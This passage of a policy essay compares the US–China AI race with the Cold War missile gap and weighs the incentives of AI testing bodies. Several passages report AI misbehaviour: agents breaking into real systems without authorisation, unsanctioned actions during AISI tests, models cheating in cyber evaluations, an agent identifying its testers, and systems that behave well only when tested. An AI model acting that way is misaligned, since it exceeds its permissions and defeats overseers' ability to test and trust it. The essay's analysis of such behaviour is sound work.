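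These writers may be right that adoption matters more, but it is hard to measure. The Cipher Brief article cites Stanford's AI Index, which ranks the United States 24th in adoption at 28 per cent, well behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Neither country is a military rival, so civilian adoption seems a poor guide to military strength. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, China's government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027, but it is unclear what the percentage refers to. The Foreign Policy article uses the missile gap to make nearly the opposite point from Vagle's, warning that Washington is watching the quality of models when it should be watching how widely China uses them.

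If adoption decides the outcome, slowing the development of new models would hurt the United States less than people fear, because it could keep adopting existing ones. Qian describes some people as drawing the opposite conclusion. They argue that China is ahead in everything else, so the United States must not lose its one advantage.

Another argument is that Chinese AI can be dangerous whoever is ahead. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, calls advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat". Its report *Red Lines* recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do, and finds that they can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. In Stanford FSI's podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker from an AI company likewise said that a steady gap of six to nine months becomes a concern once models pass certain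 thresholds. This is reasonable, since a model that can break into a power grid is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. But *Red Lines* also counts a weakness of Chinese models as a threat. It reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, which endangers their users but does not suggest that China is ahead.

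### How many months behind

The gap is easier to measure for AI models than it was for missiles. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score for each model. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the best American score was last that low, treating scores within one point as equal. Every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

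The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated how far two models lag on cyber tasks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the lowest estimate of the lag, citing market data that includes a ranking of the most-used models. Popularity depends on price as well as ability, so the ranking is weaker evidence than a test.

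Several of these estimates concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measured how far these models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
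| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | about 8 months |
| Asia Society, 2026 | Chinese and American frontier models | 2 to 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two open-weight models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |

The lag of open models and the lag of China are different measures, but people easily confuse them because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. There are exceptions, since Alibaba offers some models only through an online service and OpenAI has published the weights of some of its own. If an American company released the best open model, the open lag would shrink even if Chinese models had not improved. The fall from seven months to four in the table therefore does not show that China is catching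 up. Edwards and Emberson found that the open lag had grown slightly from the three months estimated in October 2025.

The estimated lag also depends on how one measures it. Companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that one can count from the American model just above it, count from the one just below it, or fit a smooth curve through all the scores. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi was therefore about eight months behind counting from GPT-5 and about five counting from Gemini. The uncertainty in the scores is larger still, since Kimi's range runs from 148 to 159, which includes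 even the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after it.

The same gap can look much smaller as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that the two countries' best models are only 2.7 per cent apart in Stanford's index. If the American models took many months to gain their last few points, "near parity" and "seven months behind" could both be accurate.

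None of these figures covers unreleased models. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that because China has such models, the true gap "may be smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest. American companies also hold models back, so secrecy does not obviously favour either side.

Test scores also leave out computing power, where CNAS says export controls have put China at a deficit. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* finds the United States ahead in computing power, revenue and models. It also reports that the Chinese company Z.ai claimed its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on one cybersecurity test, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the claim, and one test cannot show that the two models are equally capable.

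### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

In both the missile gap and the AI race, comparison with a rival drives policy, whatever the policy is. Officials around President Biden told Axios reporters that every move on AI was meant to keep China from getting there first, and his administration restricted chip exports. President Trump's administration cited the same race while removing Biden's rules "in service of speed", in the words of the National Institute for Public Policy (2026).

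No particular lead over China in AI seems to be enough for the United States to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could comfortably do so, and nobody had a clear answer. After Kennedy's administration learned that the missile gap did not exist, it had the same difficulty deciding how large a lead was enough, and it kept building missiles.

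The fear may also help create the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics making a similar argument about militarisation. The argument is plausible but remains a prediction.

The analogy is weaker on the facts. The Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961, though the agencies had once projected that it would have up to 500 by then. Estimates of China's lag in AI differ by a factor of about four, but all of them put China close behind. Outsiders can download and test most of the leading Chinese models, whereas in 1960 nobody outside the Soviet Union could find its missiles to count them. If an official claimed today that China was years ahead at the frontier, outsiders could refute the claim fairly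 easily.

The estimates also do not match the interests of those making them in the way the Air Force's did. CAISI, which helps to "secure and advance American leadership in AI" according to its parent agency NIST, gives one of the longest lags. That could reflect an interest in promoting American models, but a long lag makes the Chinese threat look smaller. The lag of two to three months appears in work that criticises the race, including an opinion article in The Cipher Brief that uses it to argue that chip controls have failed. American experts cited in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* put the lag at about six months or less.

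Measurements are least helpful for judging the claim that Vagle attacks, because it concerns what would happen if the United States slowed down. If both countries now advance at the same pace and American companies halve theirs, a seven-month lead would last fourteen months and a three-month lead would last six. Estimates that seem close could therefore support quite different policies.

This calculation also assumes that China would keep its pace, which is doubtful. CNAS says Chinese developers have made rapid gains through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they depend heavily on it, a slowdown by American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. How much it would slow China is uncertain, because Chinese companies also do their own research, and no test of a finished model shows how much of its ability came from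 copying.

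## What AI security bodies gain and lose by reporting danger

Two of the estimates of China's lag came from government bodies that test AI models, one British and one American. Under the budget theory, such bodies should exaggerate danger, because a small danger would leave them with little to do. But most AI evaluators also need a company's permission to test a model before its release, whereas the CIA never needed Soviet permission to look for missiles during the Cold War.

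### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test leading AI models, study safeguards and advise ministers. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and leaders who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Ministers control the UK's AI Security Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government has since scrapped the department that housed the institute, which is now in the Cabinet Office, according to its GOV.UK page, *AI Security Institute*. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, became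 its director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). No statute protects the institute, so ministers could close it or change its remit again.

The UK AI Security Institute's funding has risen as AI has come to look more dangerous. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government allotted it £240 million in 2025. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, half as much again. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that governments were under pressure to act because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently caused security incidents during testing. The theory that security bodies inflate threats to win funding predicts an increase like this, but so does the simpler idea that a sensible government spends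 more when a danger grows.

The industry also wanted the funding increase. The trade association techUK had asked for it, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the money "a welcome win". Companies may find a respected tester useful because their customers value its approval. They may also prefer a body that can only advise them over one that can stop them.

AISI can only advise. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. Companies do not have to give it new models before release, tell it about incidents, or act when its assessment differs from theirs. A foreign government can also restrict its access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testers outside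 the United States from seeing new American models, and a minister announced on 12 October that AISI had recently resumed testing them. Nothing suggests that the block was a punishment for an alarming report, but having lost access once gives AISI a reason to avoid annoying the people who can take it away.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that the British government added to a cybersecurity bill in October. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it and American companies obey it, British testers will depend less on the companies' goodwill.

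AISI also has less reason to exaggerate any one danger, because it studies many. If it found that AI was little help to people making biological weapons, it could move staff to research on cyberattacks or on controlling AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Newer British bodies that each focus on one danger would lose much more if that danger turned out to be small. The October budget included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue agents.

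### The American centre and the Super Intelligence Force

CAISI, the American counterpart, is a division of the Commerce Department and is much weaker. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

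Officials at the centre now also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move there altogether. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money.

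The centre's incentives depend on whose model it is testing. The administration wants American companies to move fast under light regulation, so a report that an American model is dangerous would be awkward for the administration in a way that a similar report about a Chinese model would not. Several of the centre's best-known evaluations were of Chinese models, but an outsider cannot tell whether this is because of pressure or because anyone can download those models. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration can reorganise the centre more or less as it likes unless such a law is passed.

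Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and they report to the president and his chief of staff. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to describe AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how agencies learn about hacks, breaches and other failures, according to *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) in Townhall, a conservative outlet. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that nobody is presenting the force as a conventional regulator.

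The president gave the force the task of keeping the United States in the lead, which implies a view of where the danger lies. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." A body with this task can safely report a large danger from China, but would find it much harder to report that American companies should slow down. It may therefore inflate one danger and play down another, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

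The Department of Justice has since set up a task force to work with Clayton's. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the new task force's founding memorandum is mostly about misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Prosecutors can be expected to focus on misuse, because they have little to do when a model misbehaves and nobody has broken the law.

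### METR and the companies' own teams

METR is a Californian non-profit best known for its "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model completes in half its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. METR relies on donations. It has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free use of their models. Its board appoints its leaders, and its donors could effectively close it by withdrawing their support.

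Many of those donors give because they think advanced AI is dangerous, so a long series of reassuring reports might eventually cost METR money. Its staff's beliefs probably matter more than money, because people who worry about AI are more likely to apply for a job there, much as officers who believed in bombers were more likely to rise in the Strategic Air Command. METR also has reasons not to exaggerate danger. It needs companies to give it access to unreleased models, and it is useful to everyone only as long as both sides trust its numbers.

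The companies' own safety teams have the best information and the least independence. Executives appoint them, pay them and can dissolve them. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was an unhappy former employee, but others have made similar complaints. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that former staff told the committee about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. The committee also found that companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them.

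The table shows each body's position in December 2026. The last two columns are inferences from the incentives, and direct evidence supports only some of them.

| Body | Money | Who can change or close it | What a high estimate brings | What a low estimate brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66m a year, with another £120m announced in October 2026 | Ministers | A stronger case for its budget, but perhaps worse relations with companies | Easier access to models, but less reason to fund it |
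| CAISSI | $10m a year | The administration | Trouble if the model is American, approval if it is Chinese | Agreement with current policy, but blame after an accident |
| Super Intelligence Force | None mentioned in its announcement | The president | Support for racing if the danger is foreign, conflict with the president if it is domestic | Support for light regulation |
| METR | Donations | Its board and donors | Attention and donors' support | Credibility with sceptics, but perhaps fewer donations |
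| Company safety teams | The company's own funds | Executives | Delay and extra safeguards, but a reputation for powerful models | A faster release, but blame after an accident |

Almost none of these bodies are in the position the Air Force was in in 1960, when it gained from a high estimate and lost almost nothing by it. AISI comes closest, but it still has to keep AI companies willing to work with it.

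### Ratings that companies gave as a precaution

Incentives only suggest where to look for inflation. The most obvious place is the ratings that companies give their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two main levels. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent model as High for biological risk, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks. Both times it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and was acting as a precaution. Anthropic had similarly applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

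These ratings are easy to defend as decisions, because a missed warning could do far more harm than a false alarm. But they are misleading as threat estimates, because they describe a worst case without estimating its probability. A reader who sees "High" will naturally assume that tests found a high level of danger, when the company found only that its tests could not show the danger to be low.

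OpenAI published the qualification together with the rating, whereas the Bush administration had kept the doubts in the Iraq estimate secret. Readers could see how weak OpenAI's evidence was if they read the whole document, but not from the headline alone.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI went further and announced that it could not rule out its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra reaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. Such a statement is almost impossible to get wrong, like the American agencies' December 1950 warning of a general war. That war never came, but OpenAI did rate Astra as Critical on 1 September.

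The second rating makes the first look better, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the same company made both from its own tests. The best outside evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose list of publications includes a September finding that, in simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks nobody had asked for more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The finding is worrying, but it is mainly about what Astra tends to do. It is weaker evidence of whether Astra could break into well-defended systems in general, which is what the Critical rating is about.

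A warning is also more credible when the institution gives something up by issuing it. OpenAI gave up something, since it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. But it began to release the model on 3 September, two days after the Critical rating, with the most dangerous cyber abilities restricted to a small group. The safeguards may have been good enough to allow this. However, customers who heard that the model was too powerful to release in full may well have wanted it more, so the rating could have served as advertising even if nobody at OpenAI intended it to.

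Companies could make these ratings much easier to judge by attaching a probability to each one. If OpenAI had estimated a 20 per cent chance that GPT-5.3-Codex was really at the High level, readers would have known how likely the precaution was to be needed. After a dozen such ratings, somebody could have checked how accurate the company's estimates were.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Fears about biology were easier to test, because researchers could give people an AI model and see what they managed to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, that assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants tried tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

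The trial's main measure was how many people completed the core of that work. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). The trial therefore found no significant benefit from AI on this measure.

With only nine successes, however, the study could easily have missed an effect. By a standard approximation, the results are consistent with AI either cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where about 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, but even that could have been chance. The results suggest that AI helped a little or not at all, and that a very large effect is unlikely.

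This is evidence that the precautionary biology ratings of 2025 overstated the danger from the models of the time. The companies had relied mostly on written tests, where models did very well on difficult questions about laboratory work. Novices in a real laboratory also have to handle equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and keep going for weeks, and good answers seem to have helped them much less than the tests implied. The ratings may still have been reasonable given the evidence the companies had at the time, which did not include the trial's results.

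The trial is no longer a reliable guide, because the models it tested are more than a year old and far less capable than those of late 2026. It also tested only novices, so it doesn't show how much AI could help a trained biologist. But it is the only randomised trial of its kind so far, and nobody has repeated it with current models. British ministers have committed £165 million to biosecurity and AI. Part of that pays for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, which would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. A small fraction of the rest would pay for a second trial.

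### What the evaluators admit about their figures

Sherman Kent admitted that the missile estimates rested on fragmentary evidence, but only in an unpublished draft. METR publishes its doubts on the same page as its results. In 2026 it stated on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The newest models were then reaching that length, and a dramatic number would have drawn the most attention. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

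METR has also published results that were unwelcome to AI enthusiasts. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to make them about 24 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it. The result is out of date as a guide to current tools, but it shows that METR was willing to publish a finding that made AI look less powerful, and so less dangerous.

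AISI has reported problems with its tests that can exaggerate danger as well as problems that can understate it, which counts in its favour. In its May 2026 post on the rapid growth of cyber capability, it described the tests it had used as a "narrow cyber suite". In July it found that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, which can inflate their scores. It has also warned that its usual limits on computing power can make models look weaker than they are.

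The institute's conclusions vary too. It reported this year that open models were closing the gap with closed ones on cyber tasks, but that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models. It found that removing dangerous material from the training data of certain biological models works as a safeguard, though further training might undo the effect. Its first general report on AI trends, in December 2025, found that companies' safeguards were improving, although its testers could still get past them. The AI minister welcomed that report for putting "evidence, not speculation" first, according to Computer Weekly. Kaufmann's most useful sign of inflation was a run of worst-case claims on unrelated questions, and AISI's publications do not show that pattern.

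Subtler biases could remain even when the reporting is honest. AISI mostly studies whether models can do harm, so even fair results will keep readers thinking about harm. Politicians also tend to drop the qualifications. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack similar to a recent one on Australian health systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He gave no date, so years without such an attack would not prove him wrong.

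### Warnings that came true

Some of the warnings were right. During 2026, AI agents under test or in training got into the computer systems of real organisations, including governments, without authorisation. The companies that built the agents have confirmed several of these cases. Sceptics can no longer call this kind of event science fiction, as they could for years.

AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July, when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, some of them against real people and organisations, according to the institute's account and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI found no resulting harm. The agents had internet access, tools, credentials and weaker safeguards than usual, so the incident is evidence about careless testing as well as about the models.

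It is also an example of a security institution missing a warning. In March AISI had published a way to measure whether agents could break out of their test environments. In April it described an agent that had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity from inside such an environment. Its researchers clearly took the general danger seriously, yet in July the institute ran tests that relied on agents staying within bounds. Anyone who sets up a test estimates the threat, even if they never write the estimate down, and AISI's estimate was too low, as were OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

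Warnings about AI's hacking ability have also held up. British officials used AI to find more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on.

This evidence supports the claims that AI can find and exploit software flaws and that developers do not fully control their agents. It gives much weaker support to the claim that AI might cause human extinction, the kind of danger existential security is about. An agent that attacks a website to finish a test is some evidence that a more capable one might do something worse, but how much worse, and how soon, is still a matter of judgement.

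### Who profits from fear and who from calm

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening people to get rules that would suit it and burden smaller competitors. In October 2026, after several attacks by rogue AI had taken place, Townhall made a broader version of the charge, calling talk of imminent attacks "doomerism" based more on science fiction than on the technology.

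Sacks had a point about motive. Large companies can afford compliance departments that small ones cannot, and they have also benefited from concern about safety in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, will give Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This is generous, but it also gets an important public laboratory used to their products. OpenAI has lobbied for more money for the American centre that tests its models. Safety organisations would struggle to raise money if donors thought the problem was imaginary.

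The opposite accusation, that companies and governments play down danger, is at least as well supported. A company that finds a serious danger may have to delay a product worth billions. A government that thinks it is in a race has reason not to examine its own country's AI too closely, and the American government has let its only specialised testing centre go without a permanent director and without publishing. Sacks himself was a venture capitalist whose job was to speed up American AI. In Britain, critics complained that Narayan's speech used alarming language but offered, in the words of Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

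People usually accuse some organisations of exaggerating danger and others of understating it, but one company can do both. A warning that a model is powerful enough to break into banks also makes the model look impressive, while a warning that its maker cannot control it does not. A company that followed its interests would therefore exaggerate how capable its models are and understate how unreliable they are, much as the Pentagon overrated the weapons it wanted to buy. The record of 2026 fits this fairly well, since companies rated capabilities higher than their evidence required and trusted their own control of the models more than they should have. However, ordinary caution about capabilities and ordinary overconfidence about control would look the same, and the companies did disclose failures that hurt their reputations.

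Which accusation fits better also depends on who is in power. In the United States, government testers in 2026 were mostly under pressure to play down danger. In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. From January, CAISSI will depend on both a White House that would rather not hear about dangerous American models and a Congress that is eager to hear about them. The centre could then have good reason to report more danger than it did in 2026, even if the models had not changed.

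## Whether an AI security body would ever declare the danger over

CAISSI is only about three years old, and an election has already changed what it stands to gain by reporting danger. This is awkward for the argument that an AI security body would never declare the danger over, because that argument needs the body's incentives to stay much the same for generations. Its steps are:

1. The long reflection has to wait until somebody finds that humanity is safe.
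2. For AI, a body that gains from danger makes that finding.
3. Bodies that gain from danger overstate it.
4. Nobody can overrule the body.
5. So the finding never comes, and the reflection never starts.

All four premises are open to doubt. Even if they were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a body that overstates a shrinking danger may still eventually report that the danger has become small.

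### What has to wait for safety

The first premise comes from Ord and MacAskill's proposed order of phases. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord compared this order to dealing with a fire, in which people should put out the flames and install alarms and sprinklers before deciding how best to use their resources.

But Ord thinks people can keep discussing values in the meantime. He told 80,000 Hours that work on the later phases could start now, and that philosophers and authors were already debating ideal futures. He saw an advantage in starting early, because people are less likely to fight over a vision that nobody can yet carry out.

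In July 2026 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, asked supporters of an AI pause, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" Dai answers in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that people first need to correct their own flaws, such as overconfidence about philosophy and strategy. He thinks humanity can become secure only after most of this work is done, because until then it might choose badly or stop reflecting too soon. Ord replied in the comments that his own order was roughly right, but that a strict sequence was a simplification. He would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and he did not want the reflection to have a formal structure.

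MacAskill has also become more flexible about the long reflection. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, published by the research group Forethought, MacAskill (2026) proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which humanity is well placed to reach an excellent future. He treats the long reflection as only one form that viatopia could take.

The first premise is therefore roughly right about action, since people would not get permission to build superintelligence without a finding of safety, but they could still debate what is valuable in the meantime, which the premise gets wrong. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that action should not wait either, because if growth stopped, people could get richer only at one another's expense and might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share.

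Declaring the danger over thirty years late would do little harm to Ord's plan. He would ideally allow thousands of years for reflection, and he estimates that humanity could wait millions before it lost an appreciable part of its future. A delay would defeat the plan only if it were permanent. But even thirty years would probably matter to the people who had to live under emergency rules for that time.

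### Who decides and who can overrule them

The UK's AI Security Institute partly fits the premise that the body deciding whether the danger is over gains from danger. CAISI did not fit it in 2026, when the administration that controlled it preferred good news. Institutions that gain from danger also don't always overstate it. The Air Force overstated the Soviet missile threat during the missile gap, but its forecasts for 1970 were too low. A body that sometimes underestimates danger might declare it over too early.

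Politicians have also overruled security institutions quite often. Kennedy's administration dropped the claim of a missile gap, Congress cut defence spending as the Cold War ended, and Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano abolished the colour-coded terrorism alerts. British ministers could close the AI Security Institute at any time.

A worldwide regime might be harder to overrule. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, notes that many small local choices are correlated, so within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks it would amount to world government. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as proper. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small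 group could veto the decision, and the regime might last forever.

Hanson's argument would apply even to a regime whose officials were honest and unpaid, because it does not depend on budgets or exaggeration. The homeland security council could not raise the alert level without a consensus, which is a small example of the kind of veto he has in mind.

Ord calls Hanson's target a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. This is a good reply to the charge that the world would be static, since a ban on superintelligence would leave people free to change their laws, cities and families. The reply is weaker against the worry about vetoes, because even a narrow ban would need enforcement in every country capable of building superintelligence, and somebody would have to decide when to lift it.

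Governments that hold emergency powers may lose more than their expert advisers when a danger is declared over. Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at Cambridge, calls politicians' tendency to seek more power in a crisis the "stomp reflex". Kemp's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) reports that 32 countries used their armed forces or military ordinances to enforce rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice of a radio interview with him, mentions the concern that such measures could quickly become normal.

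Research on natural disasters gives Kemp some support. In *Emergencies* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation of their results is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic human rights suffer more where governments can declare an emergency more easily.

Most of the pandemic measures did end, however. Britain let most of its temporary powers lapse in March 2022, and the United States ended its national emergency in April 2023. Other cases are less reassuring. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and ended it two years later, but only after parliament had written several of the powers into ordinary law. In May 2022 Hungary's government declared an emergency over the war in Ukraine just before its pandemic emergency ran out. An AI emergency could also end officially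 while the powers it created stayed in force.

### How quickly clean inspections reduce the danger

Some arithmetic shows when an honest but cautious body would declare safety. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the most advanced AI systems contain a hidden danger. Inspectors examine the systems once a year, and each inspection has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the danger if it exists. If there is no danger, the result is always clean.

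The odds that the danger exists start at 1 to 4. A clean result is half as likely if the danger exists as if it does not, so each one halves the odds. The first lowers them to 1 to 8, a chance of 11 per cent. Further clean results lower the chance to 6 per cent, 3 per cent, 1.5 per cent and, after five years, 0.8 per cent.

An official who would declare safety once the chance of danger fell below 1 per cent would do so in year five. By the threshold formula for warnings, a 1 per cent threshold implies that a mistaken declaration would hurt the official 99 times as much as a needless delay. If it would hurt 999 times as much, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent and the declaration comes in year eight. Even an official who waited for one in a million would declare safety in year 18.

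Exaggerating the danger at the start has a similar effect. If the body claimed that the initial chance was 80 per cent instead of 20, its estimate would fall below 1 per cent in year nine instead of year five. In this example, neither fear of blame nor an inflated first estimate can delay the declaration forever.

The result depends heavily on what inspections can find. The table compares the simple example with three harder cases. In the first, inspectors always find half of the possible dangers and never find the other half. In the second, inspectors find any danger half the time, but each later year brings a 5 per cent chance of a new one, because companies keep releasing new systems. In the third, inspections cannot find anything.

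| Clean inspections | Simple example | Half of dangers undetectable | New danger possible each year | All dangers undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| 2 | 6% | 11% | 8% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% | 7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 11% | 6% | 20% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 11% | 5% | 20% |

In the three harder cases, an honest official with a threshold of 1 per cent would never declare safety, however many clean results came in. The American estimators who refused to treat the absence of launch sites as evidence against Soviet missiles reasoned as if they were in the last column. A body that wanted to prolong an emergency could do the same by insisting that no test can be trusted.

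For AI, this might be partly true. The AI Security Institute has described an agent that worked out who was testing it. A system that recognises a test might behave well only during tests. If so, running the test ten times would give little more evidence of safety than running it once.

If inspectors found 90 per cent of dangers instead of half, the chance in the third case, where new dangers keep arriving, would settle at about 0.6 per cent after each clean inspection. That is low enough for the official with a threshold of 1 per cent to declare the danger over, but not for the one with a threshold of 0.1 per cent. Fear of blame can therefore prevent a declaration in this case, whereas it only delays one when no new dangers arrive.

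A pause in building more advanced systems would also help by giving inspectors time to catch up. Ord, quoted in *What is existential security?*, sees further reason for hope in the possibility that there are only a limited number of new technological dangers, so that later centuries would not keep adding more.

Real inspections also produce false alarms. Suppose harmless systems give a worrying result one year in ten, and the body then restarts its count of clean years from zero. Reaching five clean years in a row would take about seven years on average, and reaching eight would take about thirteen.

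Existential security concerns all future risk, so it requires much more than a low chance of danger from today's systems. *What is existential security?* gives an example in which humanity could last a trillion years, so that a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1 per cent. No inspector could verify a risk that low. At most, a body could certify that the present danger is small and that institutions exist to deal with later dangers.

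### Who would want an all-clear

A body that refuses to declare a danger over may be right. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing it more than ten years later. Children in Afghanistan and Pakistan were still catching polio, and anyone could check the number of cases. The organisation had a possible motive to keep the emergency going, since polio work has supplied a large part of its budget, but it ended its emergencies over Ebola, Zika and Covid-19.

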